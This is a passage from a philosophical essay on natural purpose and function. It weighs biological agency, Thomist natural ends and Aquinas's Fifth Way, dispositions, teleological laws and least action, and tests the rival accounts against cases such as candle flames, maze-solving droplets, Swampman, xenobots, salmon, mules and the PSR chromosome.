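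Walsh's better reply is to drop the claim about control. The cinquefoil's growth can depend on what getting light requires even if phytochrome and a few proteins control it entirely. On this point, the criticism succeeds against the 2022 paper but not against his earlier argument about explanation, which never required the whole plant to be a cause.

The science writer Philip Ball also thinks the critics' objections are too broad. In a survey for the John Templeton Foundation (2023), he argued that treating agency as real need not threaten standard evolutionary theory. It directs biologists to ask how living things, including single white blood cells, do what we see them do. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball agrees that it is a bold claim to say that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency, and that it needs strong evidence. Supporters who don't make that claim,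 however, need to say what the word "agency" adds.

### What the agent concept adds

Samir Okasha distinguishes several meanings of "agent" in current use. In the weakest sense, an agent is anything that does things rather than only having things happen to it. Engineers use the word for anything that senses its surroundings and responds, which includes a thermostat. Economists use it for something that chooses whatever best satisfies its preferences, and many philosophers reserve it for beings with beliefs and desires. A biologist who shows that a plant is an agent in one of these senses hasn't shown that it is one in the others.

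Okasha thinks biologists can usefully treat an organism as if it were an agent, provided that its traits all contribute to the same overall goal. They usually do, because natural selection favours traits that help the organism reproduce. But a mouse with the *t* haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it, has genes that work against one another, so it's unclear whose goal the mouse is pursuing. Okasha also thinks that behaviour alone rarely identifies a goal, so the cinquefoil's response to the filters doesn't show whether it is trying to get light, to grow or to leave descendants.

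DiFrisco and Gawne use this to pose a dilemma. If an organism's goals are just the outcomes that natural selection favoured, then biologists have been studying them all along under the name of adaptation. If they are something else, supporters should be able to say how to detect them. Male antechinuses, which are small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically that their bodies break down and they die soon after the breeding season. They live longer if researchers keep them from mating. Whether the frenzy succeeds depends on whether the animal's goal is to live or to breed, and DiFrisco and Gawne think that only counting offspring can settle which it is. Some insects lay eggs on car bonnets, apparently because they mistake the shine for water. DiFrisco and Gawne say that past selection also explains what these insects are seeking.

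Walsh's argument partly escapes the dilemma, because it concerns how means depend on goals. Even if selection gave the cinquefoil the goal of getting light, that goal can still explain which response the plant makes today. But Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, think he has shown only that explanations by goals are compatible with mechanistic ones, not that biologists could never replace them in principle. A full account of the mechanism in every kind of shade would imply what the plant would have done in each. The goal would then be a summary of what those responses have in common. They think such summaries are often useful, because they are brief and suggest what to test next, but can also mislead. For example, biologists once believed that worker bees existed to serve the queen, and so overlooked how far the workers control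 her.

Bourrat and Barron also suggest a rough test for what might have goals. Something passes if it can maintain itself and reproduce after being taken out of its place and put somewhere else in its normal environment. Most organisms pass, and so does a hive of bees, but a gene or a heart does not. Something that passes is only a candidate for having goals, so the test can't show that we learn anything new by explaining its behaviour in terms of them.

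For that, the goal would have to yield predictions that biologists don't already get from mechanisms and natural selection. Gruntman's experiment doesn't, since someone could have expected the same results from selection alone. Experiments that put organisms in situations their ancestors never met are more promising. In 2019 Maya Emmons-Bell, Michael Levin and colleagues put flatworms in a solution of barium chloride, which blocks the channels that let potassium out of cells. The worms' heads disintegrated, but over the following weeks the worms grew new heads that tolerated the barium. Flatworms have presumably had no chance to evolve a response to barium in particular.

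A supporter of agency can say that the worms found a new means to an old goal. A critic can say that barium overexcites cells much as some natural stresses do, and that an evolved response to those stresses happened to work. Researchers could test these views with several poisons that nobody has tried on the worms. Some would use the goal to predict what the worms will do, including which poisons will defeat them, while others would predict from the known mechanisms and the worms' evolutionary history. If the predictions from the goal were regularly better, biologists would have a reason to talk about agency that DiFrisco and Gawne would have to accept. If they were no better, biologists could still observe the dependence Walsh describes, but it would be harder to argue that biology needs a second kind of explanation for it.

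## The view that natural things have ends by their nature

Followers of Thomas Aquinas, known as Thomists, think a thing has an end whenever it reliably does one sort of thing rather than another. On this view, flatworms and oaks have ends, and so does phosphorus, which has no life to maintain and no ancestors. Thomists don't think the case for natural ends depends on experiments on flatworms. They add that seventeenth-century investigators stopped looking for such ends as a choice of method, and that scientists never discovered that there are none.

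The history partly supports this. Descartes thought we could not know God's ends, which is no reason to believe that nothing has an end. Silva (2019), in *From Extrinsic Design to Intrinsic Teleology*, describes how early modern philosophers gave up the idea that things have ends of their own when they gave up Aristotle's forms. They thought that matter consisted of atoms, which had shape, size and motion but no inner nature that could give them a tendency. In their view, atoms behaved regularly because God imposed laws on them, and they had not established any of this by experiment.

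Still, chemists also stopped mentioning phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and nobody says they only set it aside as a matter of method. A Thomist can answer that oxygen explained what phlogiston was meant to explain, whereas physical causes never explained what ends explain. But the Thomist then has to say what ends explain that physical causes don't.

### The Fifth Way

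Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae* contains five short arguments for God's existence, and the fifth starts from ends in nature. Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, goes through its premises. In outline, they are:

1. Natural bodies without intelligence always or usually act in the same way, so as to obtain what is best.
2. So they reach these results through a tendency towards an end, not by chance.
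3. A thing without intelligence tends towards an end only if something intelligent directs it, as an archer directs an arrow.
4. So some intelligent being directs all natural things to their ends, and we call this being God.

Aquinas uses "best" to mean what suits a thing of that kind. Human feet, for example, are good enough for walking, though many animals run faster. His "all natural things" seems to include even stones, which he thought fall towards a place where they can last. Weigel also points out a gap before the last step, since even if every arrow has an archer, one archer need not have shot them all. Aquinas fills this gap elsewhere by arguing that things with such different natures could not form a single order without a single governor.

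The first two steps matter most for the question of natural purpose, and Aquinas defends them later in the *Summa*. He argues that a cause with no definite effect of its own would have nothing to make it act in one way instead of another. Oaks, for example, produce acorns and never apples. Something must determine which effect a cause produces, and he thinks this effect therefore "has the nature of an end". The will determines it in people, while in other things it is determined by a natural inclination that comes from the thing's form.

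A chemist would say that phosphorus produces flame rather than frost because its atoms release energy when they combine with oxygen. The Thomist replies that phosphorus and oxygen atoms also reliably do one thing rather than another, so their behavior needs explaining too. Eventually the chemist reaches basic things with definite powers and can say only that they tend to act as they do. A critic can accept this and still ask why "tends to produce flame" should mean "acts for the sake of flame". Aristotle's example of winter rain, which is regular without being for anything, raised the same difficulty.

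Aquinas also has an argument from usefulness, much like the one Johansen finds in Aristotle. He argues that heat breaks things down by its nature, but this does good only up to a certain point and in a certain way, so something else must explain why it so often does good. Natural selection explains this usefulness in living things. But it doesn't explain why phosphorus burns, and it works only on organisms whose parts already have definite effects. So Darwin's theory weakens the argument from usefulness more than the argument from reliable effects.

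### The vine and the hammock

Modern Thomists often take care to distinguish Aquinas's view from Paley's. In *Aristotle's Revenge*, Feser gives the example of a hammock Tarzan makes from liana vines. The vines naturally take in water and grow in a certain way, but they have no natural tendency to serve as a bed, so Tarzan has to impose that end on them. Feser says the vine has its own ends because it has a *substantial form*, the inner nature that makes it a vine, whereas a hammock is only an arrangement of other things. On this view, Paley was wrong to treat organisms as if they were artifacts like the hammock.

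Feser agrees with Aquinas that natural ends ultimately depend on God, but he thinks showing this takes a further argument. He thinks people can find out that acorns are directed towards becoming oaks without asking what God had in mind, just as they can find out that copper conducts electricity. Newton, in *A Case of Mistaken Identity*, concludes that objections to modern intelligent-design arguments normally do not damage Aquinas's Fifth Way. Koons, in *The Fifth Way*, sees another difference. He thinks Aquinas takes it as already proved that nature has a first cause and wants to show only that this cause is intelligent.

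Other Thomists disagree. In *An Aristotelian-Thomist Responds to Feser*, George argues that Feser overlooks striking similarities between Aquinas and Paley, and forgets that human action is one of our models for action towards an end. She also argues, in *Thomistic Rebuttal of Some Common Objections to Paley's Argument from Design*, that the view of ends Feser considers vital to the Fifth Way has no bearing on it. Feser (2011), in *Thomism versus design argument*, finds this surprising because George also rejects intelligent design. The wording of the Fifth Way favours George's reading, since it mentions an archer but not forms, while Feser's reading fits better with what Aquinas says elsewhere about natural inclinations.

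Feser thinks most ends in nature have nothing to do with life. In his view, the simplest kind is found wherever a cause points towards its usual effect, as the phosphorus in a match head points towards flame and heat. Processes with several stages are more complex. In the rock cycle, for example, rock wears down into sediment, which hardens into new rock that may later melt. The ends of plants, animals and people are more complex still.

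In *Finality Revived*, Oderberg (2014) proposes that the simplest ends and human ones share "specific indifference", meaning that a power has a specific range of possible effects but is indifferent between those within the range. Water dissolves salt and sugar but not gold, and any lump of salt will do. Similarly, a person may want tea rather than coffee without wanting any particular cup. For Oderberg, the difference is that a mind can grasp its end in the abstract.

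### Dispositions and what they point to

Someone can believe that powers point towards their effects without believing in God. In *Powers* (2003), the philosopher George Molnar argued that a disposition points to its manifestation much as a thought points to its object. Just as a child can have beliefs about Santa, who doesn't exist, a vase can be fragile even if it never breaks. Molnar called this directedness "physical intentionality", where "intentionality" is the philosophical term for aboutness.

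In *Teleological Dispositions*, Kroll agrees that dispositions have a direction but rejects the comparison with thoughts, because a belief about Santa represents him, while fragility doesn't represent anything. According to Kroll, dispositions are directed in the way a process is directed towards its end. On this view, to be disposed to break when struck *just is* to be in a state directed at the end of breaking when struck.

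The obvious objection is that this gives an old fact a grander name. A fragile vase, the objector says, is simply one that would break if someone struck it, so there is no need to mention ends. Kroll replies that this definition fails in both directions:

- A person swallows poison and then an antidote. The poison was disposed to kill, but it doesn't.
- A wire that can't conduct electricity is attached to a device that makes it able to conduct whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct if touched, but until then it has no disposition to.

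One could say instead that a fragile vase would break if someone struck it *and nothing interfered*. This is trivially true if interference means whatever stops the vase breaking. Kroll thinks ends solve the problem, because interference can then mean anything that stops a process short of the end it is directed at.

A similar problem arises for actions in progress. A deluded woman who swims badly enters the sea near Boston, intending to cross the Atlantic, and drowns an hour later. She would have reached the other side if nothing at all had stopped her, but it is hard to believe that she was swimming across the Atlantic. So being on the way to a result seems to involve more than the fact that one would reach it if nothing intervened.

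Kroll's examples are good evidence that dispositions are harder to define than the objector assumed, but weaker evidence that natural things have ends. While the poison damages the person's organs, her liver may be breaking the poison down. Whether something counts as interference depends on which of these processes we have in mind. Kroll can say that each process has its own end, but we know what those ends are only because we already know what poisons and livers tend to do, so calling these usual results ends tells us nothing further about either process.

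Tugby, in *Teleology*, also bases many natural goals on powers. Like Walsh, Tugby answers the worry about causes acting from the future by pointing to what a thing can do now, since a knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything. Tugby adds that one can accept such powers without accepting Aristotle's forms. If mass and electric charge are powers too, as some philosophers of physics believe, and every power has an end, then the most basic parts of nature have ends.

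### Laws that favour an outcome

In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Thomas Nagel suggests that the laws of nature might be teleological, favouring certain ends in how matter organises itself without anyone intending the result. He argues that physics and natural selection can't fully explain consciousness or our ability to discover what is objectively true. According to Law & Liberty, he also avoids appealing to God, partly because he wants a secular theory and partly because he finds divine intervention inelegant.

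Nagel's account of such laws draws on the philosophers John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan, who asked in 2006 what teleological causation would be. An ordinary law gives the probability of each possible next step regardless of where it leads. A teleological law would make some steps more probable because they lead towards a certain outcome. It could do this only if the ordinary laws left more than one next step open.

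Suppose that a mixture of chemicals can turn into either A or B, each with a probability of one half under ordinary physics. Suppose also that A has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a molecule that copies itself, and B a 1 per cent chance. A teleological law might weight the first step by these chances, so that A formed two thirds of the time and B one third. This needn't involve backward causation, because A would still be more likely to form even in the many cases where no such molecule appeared.

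A table could list the same probabilities for each mixture without mentioning the outcome, and it would make exactly the same predictions. The case for a teleological law would be that one short rule about self-copying molecules produced the whole table, including the odds for mixtures that otherwise had little in common.

Chemists could look for a law of this kind by running the reaction many times and counting the results. The history of life on Earth would be a much worse test. Even if A and B are equally common, A leads to a self-copying molecule twice as often as B, so A comes first in two thirds of the cases that end in one. Living observers would therefore tend to find this bias in their own past whether or not a teleological law had contributed. Nobody has found the bias in a laboratory. In his review, also called *Mind and Cosmos*, Sean Carroll complains that Nagel relies heavily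 on how hard he finds the standard account to believe, which is not evidence about chemistry.

### The path of a thrown ball

In 1746 Pierre Maupertuis, the president of the Berlin Academy of Sciences, criticised Newton for arguing that only God could have arranged the planets' orbits. Maupertuis accepted that the six planets then known were unlikely to move in nearly the same plane by chance, and put the odds against it at 1,419,856 to 1. But he pointed out that an unknown physical cause might make such orbits likely. He was right, because the planets formed from a single rotating disc of gas and dust.

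Maupertuis thought his principle of least action gave him a better argument for God. Under this principle, whenever bodies change their motion, a quantity called the action is as small as possible, and he took this efficiency as a sign of a wise creator. McDonough explains that Maupertuis's colleague Leonhard Euler also saw evidence of ends within nature. Euler thought one could explain every natural effect by the maximum or minimum it achieves as well as by its physical causes. On McDonough's reading, such ends would exist even in a world that God had not chosen, which brings Euler close to Aristotle.

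In the modern version, the action belongs to a whole path. For a ball of mass m moving up and down under gravity g, it is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the flight:

> S = ∫ (½mv² − mgh) dt

Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. If g is 10 metres per second squared, we can compare three smooth paths of the same general shape:

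| Greatest height | Action, in joule-seconds |
|---|---|
| 4 metres | −32.0 |
| 5 metres | −33.3 |
| 6 metres | −32.0 |

A real ball rises 5 metres, which gives the lowest action. Very small changes to this path make almost no difference to the action, so physicists call the action *stationary* there. A stationary value isn't always the smallest. For example, light reflecting from a strongly curved hollow mirror can take the longest of the neighbouring routes. William Rowan Hamilton objected in 1833 that nature often uses large amounts of the quantity it supposedly economises, which undermines Maupertuis's argument from efficiency.

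The principle seems to involve foresight, because to use it we have to know where the ball will be at the end. But we can derive an equation from it that doesn't mention the end. Let h be the ball's actual path, and let η be any small change to the path that leaves its start and finish alone. To first order, and with a dash for a rate of change over time, the action changes by

> δS = ∫ (mh′η′ − mgη) dt = −∫ (mh″ + mg)η dt

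The second form follows from integration by parts, because η is zero at the start and the finish. If the change in action is zero for every possible η, then mh″ must equal −mg at every moment. This is Newton's law for a ball under gravity, and it describes the motion from one moment to the next. Conversely, a ball that obeys Newton's law follows a path of stationary action. The same equivalence holds throughout mechanics under standard conditions. One condition is that the forces come from a potential energy, as gravity does but friction does not.

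No observation of the ball could therefore show that one description is right and the other wrong. Euler could say that the ball moves as it does in order to make the action stationary, and a sceptic could say that the stationary action is just a consequence of how gravity acts at each moment. Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* reports that Nagel used this sort of principle to argue that teleological explanation is not special to biology, since one can put even mechanics in teleological language.

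The ball doesn't behave as if it had a goal, either. If someone knocks it aside in mid-air, it doesn't correct its course to return to the thrower's hand, and its new path has stationary action too. We choose the end point when we set up the calculation, and any point the ball can reach will do. Quantum mechanics also offers an explanation of the principle. In the method Richard Feynman published in 1948, every possible path contributes, and for large objects the contributions largely cancel except near the path of stationary action. This is the kind of undiscovered cause that Maupertuis had said Newton should allow for.

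Feser can still hold that a heavy body's tendency to fall has an end, whichever equation describes it. But he can't count the principle of stationary action as evidence for that end.

### Phosphorus under water

Chemists store white phosphorus under water because it catches fire in air. On Feser's view, it is directed at burning even while it sits in the jar. Yet nobody thinks the phosphorus is failing at anything or would be better off burning, whereas a seedling in a dark cupboard is doing badly. If both have ends, having an end doesn't explain this difference. The river cutting its valley also has an end on Feser's view, since flowing water has the power to wear away stone.

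Feser accepts that the phosphorus has an end only in a minimal sense. He says that most ends do not involve a part serving the good of a whole, as a kidney serves an organism. Thomists commonly add that living things are special because they act on themselves for their own good, for instance by growing and healing. But organisational theorists say much the same about self-maintenance without claiming that phosphorus has an end. A Thomist can reply that self-maintenance depends on simpler powers, since an enzyme helps to maintain a cell only because it reliably speeds up a particular reaction. The critic will agree about the enzyme but call its reliability a disposition rather than an end.

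Aquinas would say that the burning achieves some good. He held that existing, or becoming something more fully, is good in a basic sense. He also thought that one thing's destruction can serve the wider order, as when a lion kills to live. But if every change that brings something about is good in the basic sense, goodness in that sense can't explain why the seedling does badly in the dark. And if the good of burning belongs to the wider order, it is not a good for the phosphorus.

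### The archer

The third step of the Fifth Way resembles Boyle's view that nothing can act for an end unless a mind knows that end. The arrow in Aquinas's example has no tendency of its own to hit the target. If acorns are like arrows, their purposes come from outside them after all.

As Kochan reads Aquinas, however, the comparison holds only in part, because the acorn's power belongs to the acorn even though it comes from God. Feser similarly calls a thing's form the immediate source of its ends and God the ultimate source.

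This is a reasonable defence of intrinsic purpose, but it makes the step to God harder. If a power can be directed at an end without any mind, as Kroll and Tugby believe, the third step is false and the Fifth Way fails. If it can't, their versions without God leave something out. Feser can reply that people may recognise an end before they ask what it depends on, just as they knew that copper conducts electricity before they knew of electrons. That is true, but to show that ends depend on a mind, a Thomist has to explain what an intelligent director contributes that the acorn's own form doesn't. Aquinas's answer, as Weigel presents it, is that the end must somehow exist in a mind before the thing reaches it. A believer in powers would reply, as the Aristotelians did to Buridan, that the acorn's present power to become an oak is enough.

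## Cases on which the accounts disagree

An oak has ancestors, keeps itself alive and gets back on course after a disturbance, so most accounts of natural purpose agree that it has a purpose. They disagree about things that have only some of these features.

### Flames, convection cells and RNA

A candle flame helps keep itself burning. The philosopher Mark Bickhard, whom Mossio and Bich quote, points out that the flame stays hot enough to burn, turns wax into the vapour that fuels it, and creates a rising current of air that removes burnt gases and draws in oxygen. In this respect a flame is more like an animal than a torpedo is.

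The air current strengthens a candle flame but isn't strictly necessary. When astronauts burned candles in orbit, where hot air doesn't rise, the flames were round, dim and blue because oxygen reached them only by slow diffusion. Some of the flames on the space station Mir still lasted about 45 minutes.

A convection cell is a simpler case. When someone heats a thin layer of oil from below, the oil stays still until the bottom is hotter than the top by a certain amount. Warm oil then rises and cool oil sinks in a regular pattern, often of hexagons. Mossio and Bich report that theorists disagree about whether such a pattern helps to maintain itself. Some think the pattern constrains the motion that produces it, while others think the heat and the dish alone determine the pattern.

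Mossio and Bich side with those who think that such patterns do constrain themselves. They accept that flames and convection cells would then have intrinsic purposes in a minimal sense. But they deny that the parts of a flame have functions, because they see a flame as one constraint rather than several that maintain one another. Their theory therefore uses closure only to deny functions to a flame's parts, not to deny the flame a purpose.

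There is good reason to require several constraints, since talk of functions suggests that different parts do different jobs. But a candle may have more than one constraint. Michael Faraday explained in his lectures on the candle that the rising air cools the outside of the wax, so a rim stays solid and forms a cup for the melted wax. The cup keeps the flame supplied with fuel, the flame drives the air, and the air preserves the cup. The candle therefore looks closed when described in about as much detail as the heart, vessels and lungs were. Counting the cup and the air current as a single constraint would exclude the candle by stipulation.

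A cleaner example comes from autocatalytic sets, in which each molecule speeds up the production of another. Mossio and Bich knew of no clear case of a closed chemical network outside biology, except in theoretical models, and expected a real one to be complex enough to count as nearly alive. But by 2009 Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce had already made two RNA enzymes, each of which joins two shorter pieces of RNA to form the other. While the pieces lasted, the enzymes doubled in number about every hour. Each enzyme constrains the reaction that produces the other, so the pair seems closed, and it is far simpler than any cell.

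Lincoln and Joyce also let twelve such pairs compete for pieces, and new combinations arose and took over. On Millikan's version of the selected-effect theory, the winners therefore have the function of joining RNA, but on Neander's they don't, because she gives functions only to parts of organisms.

García-Valdecasas argues that flames and autocatalytic sets have no purpose because nothing benefits from what they do. An autocatalytic set makes more molecules but doesn't preserve the ones that produced them. A flame also uses up the wax it depends on, and he thinks such structures tend to destroy the conditions they need to exist. Bacteria in a closed flask also eat all their sugar, but many species slow down or form spores when food runs short, whereas a flame that is running out of wax does nothing to conserve it.

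He prefers Terrence Deacon's hypothetical "autogen", an autocatalytic set that also makes molecules which assemble into a shell. The shell encloses the catalysts and stops the reaction before it exhausts its materials. If the shell breaks, the reaction starts again and builds a new one. Flames don't limit their own activity in a way that preserves them, which is a better reason for excluding them than the number of constraints they have. Bich's requirement of regulation has a similar advantage, though both exclude flames by adding a condition to closure, which isn't enough by itself.

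### Droplets in mazes

*Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets* (Lagzi, Soh and colleagues, 2010) described droplets that find the shortest way through a maze. The American Chemical Society's announcement, *Oil droplets can navigate complex maze* (2010), compared the droplets to trained laboratory rats.

*Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm* (Adamatzky 2016) describes the set-up. The maze was about 16 millimetres square, with channels 1.4 millimetres wide, and held an alkaline solution. The experimenters put a block of gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at the exit and waited about 40 seconds for the acid to spread. They then put a one-microlitre droplet of oil, containing a weak acid, at the entrance. The weak acid leaks out and affects the liquid's surface tension by an amount that depends on the liquid's acidity. The surface tension therefore differs between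 the droplet's two sides, which sets up a flow that carries the droplet towards the exit.

Adamatzky compares this to a method that the computer scientist C. Y. Lee published in 1961. Starting from the exit, one labels the neighbouring squares 1, their neighbours 2, and so on until every open square has a number. Someone at the entrance can then reach the exit by always moving to a lower number. In the droplet maze, the spreading acid labels the channels, and it has reached all of them before the droplet starts moving. *Chemotaxis and auto-chemotaxis of self-propelling artificial droplet swimmers* (2016) reports a control experiment in which a different kind of droplet, with no chemical gradient to follow, wandered all over the maze.

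*Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets* (Mukhopadhyay, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes droplets that navigate without a source at the exit. The droplets, about 4 millimetres across, leak a polymer and move away from where it is most concentrated. Polymer builds up in dead ends because it can't escape, so a droplet at a junction tends to take the open channel. This works only if the droplet responds at least about as fast as the polymer spreads to the end of the channel and back, and random drifting is much slower than both.

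The researchers tested 60 droplets in a maze with 17 junctions. The droplets took about 321 seconds on average to escape, and chose correctly at their first attempt about 80 per cent of the time. If each of the 17 choices independently had that chance of being right, only about one droplet in 44 would get through without a wrong turn, so most of them must have made mistakes and turned back.

These droplets are goal-directed by the tests of persistence and plasticity, though a theorist who adopts Nagel's extra condition can object that the polymer pushes the droplet just as a temperature difference cools tea. Field theorists, who think something larger directs a thing from outside, can easily explain the 2010 droplets but find the 2026 droplets harder to explain, because each of those makes the field that steers it.

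The organisational theory has good reason to exclude both kinds, because getting out of the maze does not help a droplet persist. The polymer steers the droplet, but the droplet would be no worse off in a dead end. *Generative models of living development* (Yin and Wu, 2026) proposes a similar requirement for artificial systems, that a quantity matters to a system by the system's own standard only if, among other things, it helps to maintain the system's organisation.

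### A man with no ancestors

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, rearranging its molecules into an exact copy of him. The copy walks home and talks to Davidson's friends. Davidson asked whether this "Swampman" has thoughts, but the example is also a problem for theories of function.

Swampman's heart pumps as well as Davidson's did, but on the selected-effect theory it has no function, so it isn't malfunctioning if a blocked artery stops it. Millikan and Neander accept this, and argue that a theory of what functions are in the actual world needn't match our reactions to impossible coincidences. On Garson's wider version of the theory, Swampman's brain would get functions before his heart did, as soon as some of its synapses outlasted others because of what they did.

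Organisational theorists and Walsh can say that the function of Swampman's heart is to pump, because neither view makes function depend on ancestors. All sides agree on what the heart does and how it came to exist. They disagree only about whether to call the pumping its function, and examining Swampman could not settle that.

### Half embryos and misplaced faces

Cases of real organisms in situations their ancestors probably never met are harder to dismiss. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux killed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other grew into half an embryo. Driesch expected a similar result in 1891 when he shook two-celled sea-urchin embryos in seawater until the cells separated. Each cell at first divided as if it were still half of a whole, forming an open half-sphere. But by the next morning the half-spheres had closed into small, complete, swimming balls,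 and some later became larvae. In 1910 J. F. McClendon removed one of a frog embryo's first two cells entirely, and the other developed into a whole embryo, so Roux's result probably depended on the dead cell he had left attached.

Part of a sea-urchin embryo can't always develop into a whole larva. In the 1930s Sven Hörstadius cut embryos across the middle, and the upper half became a hollow ball with no gut. The first two divisions run from top to bottom, so each of the resulting cells gets material from both ends of the egg. This explains, without a vital force, why the cells Driesch separated could each form a whole larva, and why an embryo's ability to recover depends on how one cuts it.

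A selected-effect theorist can say that the signals between the cells were selected for building a larva and still build one in half an embryo. That seems right, but it makes their function more general than producing one particular half of the body. An organisational theorist has the same difficulty here as with any early embryo, because its organs don't yet maintain one another.

In a more recent example, *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole* (Vandenberg, Adams and Levin, 2012), researchers disrupted a pump that moves hydrogen ions across the cell membranes of frog embryos. The tadpoles developed various facial deformities. The researchers tracked the shapes and positions of facial structures as the animals grew, and found that some misplaced structures moved towards their normal positions before the tadpoles began to turn into frogs.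 They concluded that tadpoles have an innate ability to achieve the correct form.

This seems to be what Aristotle had in mind, a living thing that reaches its end by an unusual route. But Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found that some deformities do not go away. They gave frog embryos either the antipsychotic thioridazine or the antiparasitic ivermectin, then measured the tadpoles when they had just started to feed and again when their hind legs were budding. They measured cartilage in 24 to 30 animals per group and muscles in 15 to 25.

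| Measurement | After thioridazine | After ivermectin |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the eye | Abnormal, then normal | Normal, then abnormal |
| Angle of the mouth | Abnormal, then normal | Abnormal, then worse |
| Width of the front lower jaw | Improved but still too narrow | Worse in every animal |

The ivermectin deformities get worse, which is puzzling if a tadpole compares its face with a stored target. Ivermectin may damage whatever makes the correction. Tadpoles given ivermectin had too few nerves in the head and tail, whereas those given thioridazine had too many nerve branches, and Jones and colleagues suspect that nerves play a part. Or the tadpole may make no comparison, and ordinary growth may happen to undo some deformities but not others. Christopher Rose and colleagues reported in 2015 that the facial cartilages of untreated tadpoles also become more alike as they grow.

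The measurements also leave some doubt. Jones and colleagues counted a feature as corrected once it no longer differed significantly from the same feature in the untreated animals, but in a small sample a real difference can easily fail to reach significance.

### Xenobots

Skin cells taken from an early embryo of the frog *Xenopus laevis* and left in a dish can form a swimming ball covered in beating hairs, or cilia. These balls are the simplest kind of xenobot. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* points out that the same frog genome can produce either a tadpole or a xenobot. According to *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues cut some xenobots about halfway through, and the wounds closed within 15 minutes.

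In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Blackiston, Levin and Josh Bongard reported that xenobots can also reproduce, in a way. The researchers put a dozen of them, each made of about 3,000 cells, in a dish with some 60,000 loose frog cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed the loose cells into piles. In about five days the larger piles grew cilia and started to swim, and some of these new xenobots made further piles. Ball-shaped xenobots produced two generations at most. A computer search found that a C-shape gathers cells better, and xenobots cut into that shape produced up to four.

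This probably isn't reproduction in the sense that matters for natural selection. The parents supply no cells to their offspring and no instructions for building them, and the C-shape isn't inherited. A mechanical stirrer that swept the cells into similar piles would presumably work just as well. So on the selected-effect theory, piling up cells isn't a function of xenobots. Swimming isn't one either, because the cilia evolved to move fluid over the skin of a frog embryo, and a loose ball of skin that moves fluid will also move itself.

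This explanation may be too simple, because xenobots seem to differ from ordinary skin in more than their location. In 2025 Vaibhav Pai and colleagues reported that hundreds of genes are more active in xenobots than in frog embryos of the same age. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* describes similar swimming clusters made from adult human windpipe cells, so the ability to form them doesn't depend on frog ancestry or on the cells being embryonic. But windpipe cells also have cilia, which normally move mucus, so the same explanation could apply to both kinds of cluster.

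For an organisational theorist, the cells of a xenobot certainly maintain themselves, but it is less clear whether the whole xenobot does. As *Biological Robots* explains, a xenobot can live in fresh water without food, as a developing frog egg does, so its swimming doesn't feed it. Healing is better evidence of purpose in the whole xenobot, but sheets of skin close wounds too. Supporters of agency accounts would want to know whether xenobots adjust their behaviour when circumstances change, and *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* described their capacity to learn as unknown.

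### Salmon, mules and a destructive chromosome

Pacific salmon stop eating when they return from the sea to spawn. Their bodies break down on the way upriver, and they die soon after spawning. The breakdown depends on sexual maturity. In 1961 O. H. Robertson reported that kokanee salmon castrated when young could live to age eight, about twice their usual lifespan.

The selected-effect theory easily explains what the salmon's journey to spawn is for, since ancestors that spawned left descendants. On Nahas's account, the journey is part of the salmon's way of life. Organisational theorists have to say that the lineage, rather than the individual salmon, maintains itself, as Cuciniello suggested for the beet that flowers and dies.

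That solution doesn't work for mules. A mule is the offspring of a male donkey and a female horse. Horses have 64 chromosomes and donkeys 62, so a mule has 63, which don't pair properly when eggs or sperm form. Almost all mules are therefore sterile and have no lineage to maintain. On the organisational theory, a mule's heart still has a function because it keeps the mule alive, but it is hard to find a reason to say that its ovaries should make eggs. On the selected-effect theory they should, because that is what ovaries did for its horse and donkey ancestors. The strangest result comes from Bourrat and Barron's rough test, which excludes a mule looking for water because it counts only things that can maintain themselves and reproduce as candidates for having goals.

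Some genes and chromosomes spread by harming whatever carries them. In the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, fertilised eggs normally become females and unfertilised ones males. Some males carry a small extra chromosome called PSR. When a sperm containing PSR fertilises an egg, PSR destroys all the other chromosomes from that sperm. The egg then has only the mother's set and PSR, so it develops into a male, which passes PSR on in its own sperm, and the process repeats.

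Like the *t* haplotype's disabling of rival sperm in mice, this destruction is a function on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. It isn't a function on the organisational theory either, because it doesn't help maintain the organism. Calling it a function helps explain why PSR is so common, but implies that a function can benefit only a chromosome, and it isn't obvious that a chromosome can be better or worse off.

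### Which disagreements an experiment could settle

A follower of Cummins treats all these cases alike, since he thinks a function always depends on what someone wants to explain. A Thomist can find an end in any reliable effect, including the flame's heat. Both views are consistent, but neither by itself explains why a dying salmon seems so different from a dying flame. The other accounts disagree as follows.

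| Case | Past selection | Pattern of behaviour | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | No purpose | Recovers from small disturbances | Perhaps; not if purpose needs regulation |
| Maze droplets | No purpose | Goal-directed | No purpose |
| Swampman | Heart has no function | Goal-directed | Heart has a function |
| Xenobot swimming | Side effect of cilia | Not yet clear | Doubtful for the whole ball |
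| Salmon's journey | For spawning | Goal-directed | Only if the lineage counts |
| Mule's ovaries | For making eggs | Does not apply | Not for making eggs |
| PSR chromosome | Function for Millikan, not for Neander | Does not apply | No function |

The disagreements about Swampman, mules and PSR are about what "purpose" and "function" mean. Nobody disputes how PSR spreads or why mules are sterile. A biologist may have good reasons to prefer one meaning, but they concern its usefulness in her work, for instance because she studies evolution rather than physiology.

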